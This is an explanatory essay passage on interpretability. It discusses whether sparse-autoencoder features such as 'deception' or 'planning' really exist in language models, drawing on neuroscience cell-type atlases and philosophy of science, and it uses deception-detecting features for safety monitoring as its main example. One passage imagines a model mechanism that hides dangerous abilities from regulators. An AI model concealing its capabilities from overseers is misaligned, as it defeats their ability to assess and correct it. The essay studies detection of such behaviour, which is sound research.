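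*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) explains why stable effects would matter. A causal model should keep making correct predictions in new circumstances as long as the causal mechanism hasn't changed. If it doesn't, either its variables aren't the real causes or they describe the system at the wrong level of detail. Splitting can cause the second problem. Suppressing one fragment of a "lying" feature might change the output on only some prompts, while suppressing all of them together has a consistent effect. If the group's effect is just as inconsistent, the features probably aren't the real causes.

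### From information to representation

Even a stable effect doesn't show that the model represents the concept in the label. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for this in 2023, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
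- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe can test the information condition, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes in its account of Harding's view. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, who gives a similar set of conditions, measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

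Here $R$ is the internal state, $z$ is the property and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model ends half of its couplets with "rabbit", and a feature fires early in 80% of those couplets and 10% of the others. The feature then carries about 0.4 bits of information about the ending, out of a possible 1 bit.

Carrying some information is a very weak requirement. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but someone navigating with the map isn't using that information. One network in *PHYSSAE* had an error of about 95% on a problem about a moving wave, yet the value of one of its features had a correlation of 0.95 with $x - 30t$, the position relative to the wave. Since the network received $x$ and $t$ as inputs, it could easily carry this information without using it to solve the problem.

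The model also has to use the information in a way that fits its content. A person who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not as a map. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model's text incoherent shows that the activation affects the output, but not that the model uses it as information about deception.

The misrepresentation condition can help tell a model's mistake from a bad label. Suppose a feature labelled "starts with S" fires on "cat". If this makes the model output S as the word's first letter, the model has probably misrepresented the word. If the model still outputs C, the label may be wrong, or the model may not use the feature for spelling. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the condition redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman's conditions leave it out.

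Plans are an awkward case because they aren't true or false the way descriptions are. Yetman limits his account to states that are supposed to match the world, which excludes states that are supposed to change it. For a planned rhyme, the nearest equivalent of misrepresentation is a failed plan, such as when a "rabbit" feature is active at the start of a line but the line ends with another word.

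### Borrowing tests from psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem when they name a test after a trait such as anxiety. They say the test has *construct validity* if it measures that trait. Donald Campbell, who strongly influenced Wimsatt, helped develop two of the standard checks. Different tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

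Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies a checklist of this kind to SAE features. It places them between "proposed" and "causally suggestive", its two lowest grades, with a few features such as "Golden Gate Bridge" close to the higher one. Its main criticisms are:

- Researchers rarely say in advance what result would count against a label.
- They rarely test whether a "deception" feature stays silent on sarcasm, fiction and other similar text.
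- Steering often uses 5 to 10 times a feature's normal strength, which may push the model outside its normal range.
- Training an SAE creates the set of features that the researcher then measures.

Mechanistic Validity also sets out a table for comparing two SAE seeds, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights, but fills in only the comparison between seeds. The empty entries are too harsh as a description of the whole field, because Chanin and colleagues compared features with probes for every letter of the alphabet. According to the checklist, supporting a label with the passages used to write it is also circular. That is true, but detection scores use fresh passages. The criticism is fairer for mental concepts. Berg and colleagues, for example, report no test of their "deception" features with another dictionary.

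### A "planning" feature, test by test

Suppose a dictionary of 65,000 features has one labelled "planning". It fires at the ends of lines in rhymed verse, before recipes, and before the model starts a task with several steps. The results in this example are all invented.

Researchers retrain the dictionary with ten new seeds and find a close match for the feature in nine, so they can be 95% confident that the probability of it reappearing is at least 0.6. They also find the feature when they use a new sample of text, but not in a network with random weights. They can now say that SAEs of this kind usually learn the feature and that it depends on something the model learned in training, but not yet that it has anything to do with planning.

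In a dictionary four times as large, the feature splits into three, one each for verse, recipes and tasks. Together, the three fire on 96% of the tokens on which the original fired. Another SAE design gives a similar group. These results support treating the three features as a group for monitoring, but count against the idea that "planning" is a single unit. If the group had covered only 60% of the original's tokens, a monitor that used all three features would have missed the other 40%.

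The researchers then write 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they require planning. For example, one prompt asks for a rhymed couplet and the other for an unrhymed one. A probe on the full activations scores an AUROC of 0.93, and a probe on the three features scores 0.90. The features don't fire on a politician's speech about "our plan for growth". These results support the detection claim that the group fires when a prompt calls for planning. If the features had fired on the speech and not on the couplets, "talk about plans" would have been a better label.

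Next, they suppress the verse feature at the end of the first line. This lowers the share of couplets that rhyme from 80% to 35%, while suppressing random features of equal strength lowers it only to 78%. Suppressing the verse feature has no effect on recipes. They can now make a use claim about rhyme, but not about planning in general. A shared planning mechanism would have been more plausible if each feature had disrupted all three kinds of text.

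To test the unit claim, the researchers suppress other directions in the space spanned by the verse feature and its closest neighbours. If a rotated direction lowers the share of rhymes to 37%, the effect probably belongs to the subspace rather than to the original direction. If only the original direction has this effect, and it returns across seeds, sizes and SAE designs, the unit claim has real support. Even then, the evidence favours the feature only over the alternatives they tried.

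Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit on what refusal experiments can show. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack. Likewise, the model in this example might have a second way of preparing rhymes that the verse feature doesn't affect.

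### When a test fails because the instrument is weak

A failed test doesn't always mean that the property is absent. Eronen argues that robust evidence justifies believing that something is real, but that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that it is unreal. In 1969, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded hundreds of cells in cat retinas and found three unusual ones whose firing rose steadily with the brightness of the light. No other method had detected such cells, and Barlow and Levick thought it risky to treat them as a distinct type.

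Decades later, other researchers found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment. These cells behave much like the three from 1969 and are probably the same type. Researchers can now detect them with stains, electrical recordings and genetic experiments. The cells already existed in 1969, but the evidence for them was weak.

A rare property in a language model could be in the same position, since an SAE may learn a feature for it in some runs but not in others. Some tests can't detect a property however often researchers repeat them. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one by looking at it or weighing it, but a magnet shows the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that interventions can fail too, since removing a part of the network that the model normally uses may change nothing if another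 part compensates.

A failed test, like an inactive feature, is informative only if the method is sensitive enough to detect information that the model does have. To measure this sensitivity, researchers could train a copy of the model to store a known piece of information, such as a secret word that it must use at the end of a line, and then run the same tests on the copy. The cases that involve this information should be as rare as those the researchers want to study.

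Suppose researchers think a property is as likely to exist as not, and their test gives a false positive 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a negative result lowers the probability that the property exists to 5% if the test detects 95% of planted properties, but only to 42% if it detects 30% of them. In the second case, they would do better to improve the test.

This defence has limits, because if researchers attribute every failure to the instrument and every success to the model, no result can count against the label. Mechanistic Validity suggests rejecting a "deception" label if strengthening the feature doesn't make the model's output more deceptive. Researchers should choose such conditions before running the tests, and use planted properties to check that the tests are sensitive enough for a failure to count against the label.

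## How has neuroscience handled cell types that depend on the clustering?

Neuroscientists sort neurons into types with clustering algorithms, and the number of types they get depends on the settings, much as an SAE's features depend on its size and seed. They were working on this problem before SAEs were used on language models, and they can check their types against evidence that the clustering never used. Some of their methods would work for features too. But a neuron exists whether or not anyone assigns it to a type, which isn't true of a feature.

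### From gene activity to clusters

Nearly all the cells in a mouse carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them at a given time. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies a cell has made of each gene. The resulting list of thousands of counts is called the cell's expression profile. An algorithm groups cells with similar profiles into clusters, which researchers treat as candidate cell types.

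The cell types that researchers find depend on which cells they sample. A type that makes up one cell in a thousand will contribute about two cells to a sample of 1,700, too few to form a convincing cluster, but about 24 to a sample of 24,000. Gaps in the sample can also make a gradual change look like a boundary. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* describes an example from the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neurons from the visual area and a distant motor area had distinct profiles, but when researchers sampled the areas in between, they found a gradual transition.

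The number of clusters also depends on the resolution, which controls how finely the algorithm divides the cells, and on the rule for merging clusters that are too similar. Suppose two clusters differ in the activity of one gene by 0.3 standard deviations, and the rule merges them unless the difference is statistically significant. With 20 cells in each cluster, the difference is about 0.9 standard errors, so they merge. With 2,000 cells in each, it is about 9.5 standard errors, so they stay separate, although nothing about the brain has changed. A rule can also require a minimum difference, but someone has to choose it.

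### From 49 types to 5,322 clusters

Tasic, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Adult mouse cortical cell taxonomy revealed by single cell transcriptomics*, found 49 cell types in the mouse visual cortex, including 23 types of inhibitory neuron. They sequenced 1,679 cells, according to *Age-Related Gene Expression in the Frontal Cortex Suggests Synaptic Function Changes*, which reused their data. Of these, 1,424 belonged reliably to a single cluster, and the remaining 15% or so were intermediate.

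In 2018, the group published a larger study of 23,822 cells from the visual cortex and a distant motor area, according to *satuRn*, another paper that reused the data. The number of inhibitory types rose from 23 to 60. The second area probably doesn't explain much of the increase, because inhibitory types are largely the same across the cortex. The larger number of cells and the different analysis are more likely causes.

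*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole mouse brain and has the largest count, with 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. The team sequenced about 7 million cells and kept about 4 million after filtering out damaged cells and mixtures of debris, which can look like new types. This strict filtering probably removed some real types too, since large neurons are easily damaged when separated from the surrounding tissue. To fill some of the gaps, the team added 1,687 cell nuclei, belonging to 33 clusters, from the midbrain and hindbrain.

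*Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain, which has only 308 clusters. It used different methods, so we can't tell from the two counts how many types there are. Biologists call people who prefer a few broad categories *lumpers* and people who prefer many narrow ones *splitters*. Both can be right about the same cells if they describe different levels of detail. Yao and colleagues sorted their clusters into 338 broader groups, called subclasses, which is close to the other atlas's count of 308.

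### Do different laboratories find the same types?

*Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, a method for comparing cell types across studies. It hides the type labels in one dataset and predicts them from the others. Each unlabelled cell receives votes from the labelled cells, weighted by how similar their expression profiles are. If the cells that one laboratory calls type B get the most votes for another laboratory's type A, the two types probably match. The match is measured by an AUROC, which here is the chance that a random cell of type B gets a higher score for type A than a random cell of another type from the same dataset.

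Crow and colleagues used this method on inhibitory neurons from three datasets. Two datasets had types defined by clustering, 23 from Tasic and colleagues and 16 from Zeisel and colleagues. The third had six types that Crow's team had selected using known properties, such as marker genes and developmental origin. Of the 45 types, 24 matched a type in another dataset, and these formed 11 shared types.

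All six preselected groups had a match. The two clustered datasets agreed less well, since only seven of the 11 shared types included a type from each. But a missing match didn't always mean a type was spurious. Almost all the types that Tasic and colleagues had found in one family of neurons resembled a single group in the third dataset, with scores above 0.9. They had apparently split a group that the other laboratory kept whole, as a larger dictionary might split a feature.

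These figures aren't directly comparable with the overlap between SAE training runs, because the matching rules differ. But agreement between laboratories is harder to achieve, since the laboratories used different animals and methods, whereas the seed experiments changed only the random starting weights.

MetaNeighbor can detect subtle differences. Crow and colleagues took excitatory neurons, which increase the activity of other neurons, and replaced almost 90% of their gene data with data from inhibitory neurons. MetaNeighbor still distinguished the altered cells from inhibitory neurons with an AUROC of 0.71, even when the altered cells made up only 1% of the total. But Crow and colleagues warned that this kind of agreement gives an optimistic picture, because all the data measure gene expression, which was also used to define most of the types. They called for other kinds of evidence.

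*A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* later combined data on gene expression with data on chemical and structural features of the DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. It reports more than 56 neuron types that replicate well across analysis methods, sequencing technologies and both kinds of data.

### Measuring shape and electrical behaviour in the same cell

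A technique called Patch-seq provides evidence not used in gene-based clustering. A researcher attaches a glass pipette to a single neuron, injects current and records the electrical response. The pipette also fills the neuron with a substance that can later be stained to show the cell's shape, then draws out some of the cell's contents for RNA sequencing.

In *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) studied 4,270 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517 of them. They wanted to explain why sorting neurons by gene expression had given 60 types in this area, while sorting them by shape and electrical behaviour had given only 26.

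Classifiers trained to predict a neuron's gene-based category from its electrical behaviour alone identified the subclass more than 90% of the time, but the exact type only about 61% of the time. Adding the neuron's shape raised accuracy on the exact type to just 62%. That is far better than guessing among the 38 types tested, but it still puts many neurons in the wrong type.

Gouwens and colleagues then combined all three kinds of data to define 28 types. A classifier could predict a cell's type from its shape and electrical behaviour about 78% of the time, partly because it had fewer types to choose from. The number 28 also came from a clustering algorithm, so it summarises the data and may not be the true number of types.

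Most pairs of gene-based types differed significantly in their electrical properties, but this doesn't establish a boundary between them. If we divide a group of people at the median height, the two halves will have very different average heights, even though height varies continuously. To show that two types are separate, researchers also need evidence that few cells fall between them.

*Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) used Patch-seq on more than 1,300 neurons, including examples of 77 of the 90 known gene-based types in that area. Broad families differed clearly in shape and electrical behaviour, but within a family these properties often changed gradually from one type to the next, with many cells in between. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, differences in gene expression and differences in electrical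 behaviour had a correlation of 0.60.

Some narrow types still stood out, such as chandelier cells, which formed a distinct group with consistent electrical behaviour. But Scala and colleagues think the classification of cortical neurons looks less like an olive tree, whose leaves are small and numerous, than like a banana tree, which has only a few big ones. If they are right, a complete list of discrete types may be impossible.

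The data from the two Patch-seq studies agree well, and Gouwens and colleagues also saw continuous variation. The studies differ mainly on whether a list of types is a good way to describe the data.

### Regular spacing in the retina

In the retina, the positions of cells can help settle such disagreements. Cells of the same type are often spaced fairly evenly, so that together they cover the whole visual field. The positions of different types are mostly independent of each other.

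Spacing can reveal when researchers have wrongly combined two such types or split one. In a combined group, some cells will be right next to each other, because the two types' patterns overlap at random. If one type has been split in two, the cells in one half will still be spaced apart from those in the other.

A simple measure of regularity is the average distance from each cell to its nearest neighbour, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio is about 1.9 for randomly scattered points and higher when the spacing is more even. A clustering algorithm that uses only gene expression has no information about position, so overfitting can't produce a regular pattern.

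Not all retinal types have regular spacing, and the test is hard to apply to other parts of the brain. Yao and colleagues used location more loosely. They measured gene activity in intact brain slices and found that every subclass had its own spatial pattern, which they took as strong support for their classification. They had also used spatial information to refine the classification, so the spatial patterns aren't completely independent evidence for it.

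A distinctive location is also weaker evidence of a boundary than regular spacing. In one family of excitatory neurons, Scala and colleagues found that depth in the cortex changed gradually along with gene expression. Each type had its own typical depth, but no clear boundary separated one type from the next.

### Keeping several levels

Neuroscientists have dealt with much of this uncertainty by organising types into a hierarchy. The atlas by Yao and colleagues has 34 classes, divided into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Researchers can therefore make a claim about a subclass without defending every cluster inside it.

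The upper levels are generally more reliable. When Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the cells and tested it on the rest, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. This test measures how well a classifier can assign new cells to existing categories, not whether another clustering would produce the same categories. Yao and colleagues say that some clusters may not be true types and that the whole scheme may need revision.

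Revisions can affect the upper levels too. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* uses comparisons between species to move an entire group of inhibitory neurons to a different place in the classification.

The atlas also has to distinguish a cell's type from its current state. Yao and colleagues collected more than a million cells during the dark part of the mice's daily cycle. The activity of body-clock genes differed in the dark, but cells from the light and dark periods were mixed together in every subclass except one, which had only 22 cells. The main categories therefore don't just reflect the time of day when the researchers collected the cells.

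### What SAE researchers could borrow

Names for cell types often show where the type belongs and what defines it. In the atlas, "SCH Six6 Cdc14a Gaba" gives a brain region, two genes and the chemical the neurons use to send signals. Other laboratories can check each part. A name such as "deception / false statements / phishing" would show how a narrow feature relates to a broader concept, and someone searching for "deception" would find it. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a shared naming system for neurons. SAE features have no shared naming system, so two dictionaries may use the same label for different things.

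The top level of such a name would have to refer to a group of features, because absorption can stop a general "deception" feature from firing on a phishing email. A chandelier cell, by contrast, automatically belongs to its broader family.

Researchers could also report the resolution at which they found a feature, including the dictionary's size and L0, and whether the feature stays whole, splits or disappears at other settings. For example, "one of three lying features at dictionary size 65,000, which merge into one at 16,000" would be much more informative to a user than "the lying feature".

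Gouwens and colleagues also graded how confidently they could assign each neuron to a type. Of the 4,270 neurons, they rated 2,955 as highly consistent, 900 as moderately consistent and 415 as inconsistent. They normally used only the highly consistent neurons when comparing individual types. Anyone publishing a dictionary could grade its features by reappearance probability in the same way, so that others could leave the least reliable ones out of an analysis.

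The most important lesson is to look for a second kind of evidence, such as the probes and interventions discussed earlier. Patch-seq also suggests comparing features with that evidence at several levels of grouping, because a group of deception features might predict a model's behaviour well even if the boundaries between the individual features mean little.

### Where the comparison fails

Two laboratories that cluster neurons differently may assign the same neuron to different types, but they can still agree that it is one neuron and measure it again. An SAE breaks an activation into parts that approximately add up to it, and another SAE may break the same activation into different parts. The activation exists before anyone trains an SAE, so it, rather than the feature, is the closest equivalent of a neuron.

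Splitting one cluster of neurons in two needn't affect any other cluster, but adding a feature to an SAE can change what the existing features represent or when they fire, because the features jointly reconstruct each activation. Absorption and hedging are both errors of this kind.

Broader cell types are usually more reliable, but we can't assume the same of broader features. Small dictionaries tend to merge properties that occur together, and their features aren't always more stable across training runs than those of larger ones.

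Researchers can also study the developmental origin of cell types separately from the clustering. Inhibitory neurons come from a few regions of the embryonic brain. Scala and colleagues found that one type, which probably has a different origin from the rest of its family, had the same characteristic shape as some of its relatives. Grouping cells by origin can therefore give different results from grouping them by adult form, and each provides information that the other doesn't.

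Evolution provides further evidence about cell types, which Yao and colleagues compare to species because both evolve from common ancestors. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* drew on this shared ancestry to build one classification for mice, marmosets and humans. SAE features have no such ancestry. Researchers could study when in training a language model learned to distinguish lies from mistakes, but that would be the history of a property the model represents, not of the feature, which doesn't exist until someone trains the SAE.

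Neuroscientists can keep improving the same atlas because the cell types of laboratory mice change little from year to year. Yao and colleagues provide a tool that matches new data to their existing categories. A new language model, by contrast, has different activations and usually needs a new dictionary, so its developers would have to show that the old labels still apply.

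## Can a feature be real if it depends on the dictionary?

A feature exists only after someone has trained an SAE, and a different SAE might not have it. One could argue that because features depend on our choices, they aren't in the model.

Maps are a good reason to doubt this argument, because Britain's coast is real even though how we describe it depends on scale. A small-scale map leaves out bays that a larger-scale one includes, and the coast's measured length is about 2,800 km with a 100 km ruler but 3,400 km with a 50 km one.

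A better question is which statements are true for every acceptable choice of ruler or dictionary. "Dover is on the coast" is true whichever ruler we use, but "the coast is 2,800 km long" is not. Specifying the ruler fixes this, as in "the coast measures about 2,800 km with a 100 km ruler". In the earlier example of a model that encodes the time of day on a circle, "the model encodes the time of day in this plane" is true whichever dictionary we train, while "one of the features means noon" is true of only some dictionaries.

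We have to decide which dictionaries are acceptable without considering whether they contain the feature, though. It is reasonable to exclude a dictionary because its L0 is so low that properties merge, but not because it lacks a "deception" feature. Even if all acceptable dictionaries agree, they may be wrong, because SAEs share assumptions that may not fit the model.

### A giraffe feature in a model that doesn't use giraffes

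Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers compute the shapes from only those numbers.

An SAE trained on the later layers may well learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active feature per drawing is much sparser than fifty. A larger one may add "fat giraffe" for the same reason. The "giraffe" feature could appear in every dictionary and pass the usual tests. It would fire on requests for giraffes, and adding its direction would make a drawing more like a giraffe. But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

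Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Suppose a giraffe has size 5 and furriness 1, and a bear has size 3 and furriness 4. A mammoth with size 5 and furriness 4 is then 0.47 of a giraffe plus 0.88 of a bear. This reconstruction is exact apart from rounding, even if the model represents the mammoth only as large and furry. Researchers could test which description is right by changing the furriness direction alone. If every animal becomes furrier and nothing else about it changes, the model is computing with attributes.

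The example may exaggerate the problem for language models, which do many different tasks. A dictionary that must also include features for Latin grammar and computer code may not have room for features for a thousand animals, so learning the fifty attributes may work better. This advantage shrinks as the dictionary grows.

Whether "giraffe" is a mistake also depends on what a feature is supposed to be. Realists, pragmatists, structuralists and pluralists disagree about this.

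### Realism: the model has true units

Realists think that a model has true units and that current SAEs find them imperfectly. They think the attributes are real and "giraffe" is an error. The strong feature hypothesis is a demanding version of this view. It holds that a model uses directions to encode *everything* it represents, and that each direction stands for something a person could understand. The many known examples of interpretable directions support only the weaker claim that models encode *some* properties this way.

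The best recent case for realism comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of $M$ atoms, using at most $K$ at a time:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is usually zero. They also assume that small groups of directions are never close to redundant, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in many different proportions. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least $2K$ active features on some inputs.

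This excludes compounds such as the "blue square" feature discussed earlier, but only because of the assumption about proportions. A "blue square" feature adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it fails if their strengths vary independently. But if every blue square activates both properties equally, the compound works perfectly and is sparser.

Their second result concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If the atoms are ranked by how often they occur, and $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ is certain to recover that atom when

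$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. Roughly, the atom has to be more common than all the atoms beyond the first $m$ put together. This is a strict condition. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and there are ten times as many atoms as features, the atoms left out occur 2.3 times as often as the single most common atom, so the theorem may guarantee nothing. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem promises.

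The theory predicts that many features will persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis.

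The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. A feature for the initial letter "a" appeared to do so, but the sparsity setting seems to have caused most of its splitting. With 512 features in the dictionary, it fired on 96% of inputs that began with "ab". With 2,048, it fired on 24%, and a separate "ab" feature had taken over part of its direction. The general feature detected "a" well again in the largest dictionaries, but the larger dictionaries also used more active features per input, up to 128 instead of 32. When the smaller dictionaries used 128 too, the dip in detection disappeared. This fits the realist view that better settings reveal the true units, although the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier still had substantial absorption with 240 active features per token.

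Persistence doesn't show that a feature is an atom. In the smaller Gemini dictionary, one feature fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues could break it down into more specific features from their largest dictionary, whose features they used as stand-ins for atoms. An even larger dictionary might break those features down too. Features could also persist because the texts contain common groupings that every SAE learns, as in the giraffe example.

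Even if atoms exist, people may not have names for them. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear role but may not correspond to anything in the input. Even a complete list of a model's atoms would not include deception if the model deceives people without representing deception, just as the earlier chess program plays discovered attacks without representing them.

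### Pragmatism: features are useful divisions

Pragmatists avoid the question of true units and judge a set of features by what people can do with it. Paulo and Belrose take this approach when they describe SAE features as a useful decomposition, as do Leask and colleagues when they advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. By this standard, "giraffe" is a good feature for predicting which animal the model will draw but a bad one for working out how it draws.

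*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which level is correct. Similarly, one set of features might be best for controlling a model's output and another for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each set by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

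The pragmatic view matches how people use SAEs, and it doesn't require showing that a feature is unique. Its main difficulty is with untested cases. Suppose two dictionaries are equally good at flagging deception in a thousand test conversations but give different results on a new kind of conversation. Past usefulness gives us no reason to prefer either. If we knew which one followed the model's own mechanism, we would have a reason to trust it on the new cases. Safety monitoring depends on such cases, so pragmatists also need to know why a set of features works.

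### Does success show that an explanation is true?

Realists think they can explain that success. In philosophy of science, Hilary Putnam argued that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this "no miracles" argument twice. First, neural networks make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, the explanation probably matches the network's own mechanism. They conclude that we should be realists about features as variables in a model's computation, and that each model has a single ideal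 explanation.

Few explanations based on SAEs are that successful, since most dictionaries leave out part of the activation even at a single layer. The argument also depends on how many of the proposed explanations are true. Suppose 5% are true, and the tests pass 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Then only a third of the explanations that pass are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the argument that takes this base rate into account, but nobody knows the rate for features.

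The "giraffe" feature would also successfully predict and change drawings, even though the later layers use only attributes, because requests for giraffes reliably produce the same combination of attributes. So success is evidence that a feature tracks something in the model, but the feature may not be a variable the model itself uses.

The conclusion that only one ideal explanation exists is even harder to defend. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to exhaustively list possible explanations and count those that passed the standard tests.

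They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could implement their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 matches with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm. Many of these explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where.

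XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in the experiment, so it is not surprising that many explanations fit. A language model has far more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

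Méloux and colleagues studied circuits in toy networks, so their counts don't apply to SAE features. But they found that an explanation can pass a strict causal test without being unique, which is also a concern for steering experiments.

### Structuralism: the shared structure is real

When several explanations work equally well, structuralists look for what the explanations have in common. Méloux and colleagues compare their result to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a moving object with different basic quantities but make the same predictions. A structuralist would say that what the two versions share is real and that the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

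The history of physics offers an argument for this view. Augustin-Jean Fresnel found correct equations for how light reflects from a surface, although he thought light was a vibration in an invisible ether. Later physicists abandoned the ether but kept the equations. Similarly, SAE features may differ from one dictionary to another while the subspace they lie in stays the same, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable features. For the circle of times, the plane and the order of the hours are real, and the directions a dictionary uses to describe them are a choice of coordinates. In the drawing model, "giraffe" and "elephant" would be one way to describe points in a fifty-dimensional space.

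But we may learn little from finding that a subspace is stable. The full activation space, for example, appears in every dictionary's results and can contain every concept. We learn more from stability when the subspace is smaller.

Structuralism can also go too far in treating directions as interchangeable. Suppose a model encodes "French" and "Python code" along two perpendicular directions, and the two rarely occur together. In the plane containing both, nearly all activations lie along one direction or the other. If we rotated both directions by 45 degrees, we could still describe every point, but most would need two directions instead of one. The original pair therefore describes the data better. Many individual features also return in nearly every training run, which would be hard to explain if every direction in their subspace were equally good.

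This isn't decisive, because requests for giraffes also form a line in the activation space, which supports a "giraffe" direction too. To find out which directions the model itself uses, researchers have to study how later layers process them.

### Pluralism: several classifications can be real

Pluralists agree with pragmatists that there is no single correct way to divide up a model, but they think several ways can describe it truthfully. They often draw on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, a regularity that lets us describe or predict something much more efficiently than by listing every detail. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use this idea to defend grammatical categories in language models. They argue that a pattern can be real and explain behaviour without corresponding to any one mechanism. Dennett's example is belief. Most people believe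 that the moon is not made of cheese, although they have never thought about it and probably have no separate brain state for it.

On this view, both "giraffe" and "furriness" can be real. "Giraffe" is a pattern in what people request and what the model draws, while "furriness" is a variable that the later layers use. The two conflict only if someone claims that the later layers use "giraffe" as a variable.

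The philosopher John Dupré defends a similar view of kinds in biology. A cook and a botanist sort plants differently, and both classifications can reflect real differences between plants. An example from Williams and colleagues shows how this could apply to deception. They imagine three mechanisms that make a model withhold information. One makes it hide dangerous abilities from regulators, another makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it tell people with chest pain to seek emergency care instead of giving them a diagnosis. Someone studying how models suppress information might group all three together, while a safety team would want to remove only the first.

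Pluralism risks accepting too much, because if any grouping that helps someone is real, it is hard to say that a label is ever wrong. Richard Boyd's account of kinds is stricter, since it requires a causal mechanism that keeps a kind's typical properties together. To apply it to deception, researchers could train a model to stop making false statements and check whether it also conceals less. If it did, and its other honest behaviour didn't change, that would be some evidence that lying and concealment belong to one kind in that model. If lying and concealment changed independently, "deception" might still be a useful human category, but it would be a weaker candidate for a kind within the model.

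Pluralists also can't explain every difference between dictionaries as a difference in level of detail. Cells are parts of organs, so biologists can move between the two levels. But absorption can produce a feature for "animals except dogs", which doesn't correspond to any level of detail.

### What the four views imply for "deception"

The views differ least about whether a feature detects deception and most about whether it is a unit of the model:

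| View | Detection claim: it fires on deceptive text | Use claim: the model uses it as deception | Unit claim: it is one of the model's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | May fail because the SAE found the true unit imperfectly | Needs evidence that the effect comes from a true unit and not from a mixture | Either true or false, though current dictionaries may not settle it |
| Pragmatism | Holds if the feature works well enough for a given task | Means that changing the feature has predictable effects | Not worth making |
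| Structuralism | May hold for a group of features that covers the right subspace | Applies to the subspace, unless one direction has a distinct effect | True of the shared structure, but rarely of one feature |
| Pluralism | May hold for several overlapping groupings | Needs separate evidence for each grouping | May hold for "a" unit at one level, but not for "the" unit |

None of these views makes it any easier to establish the detection claim, because researchers still have to test the feature on known cases.

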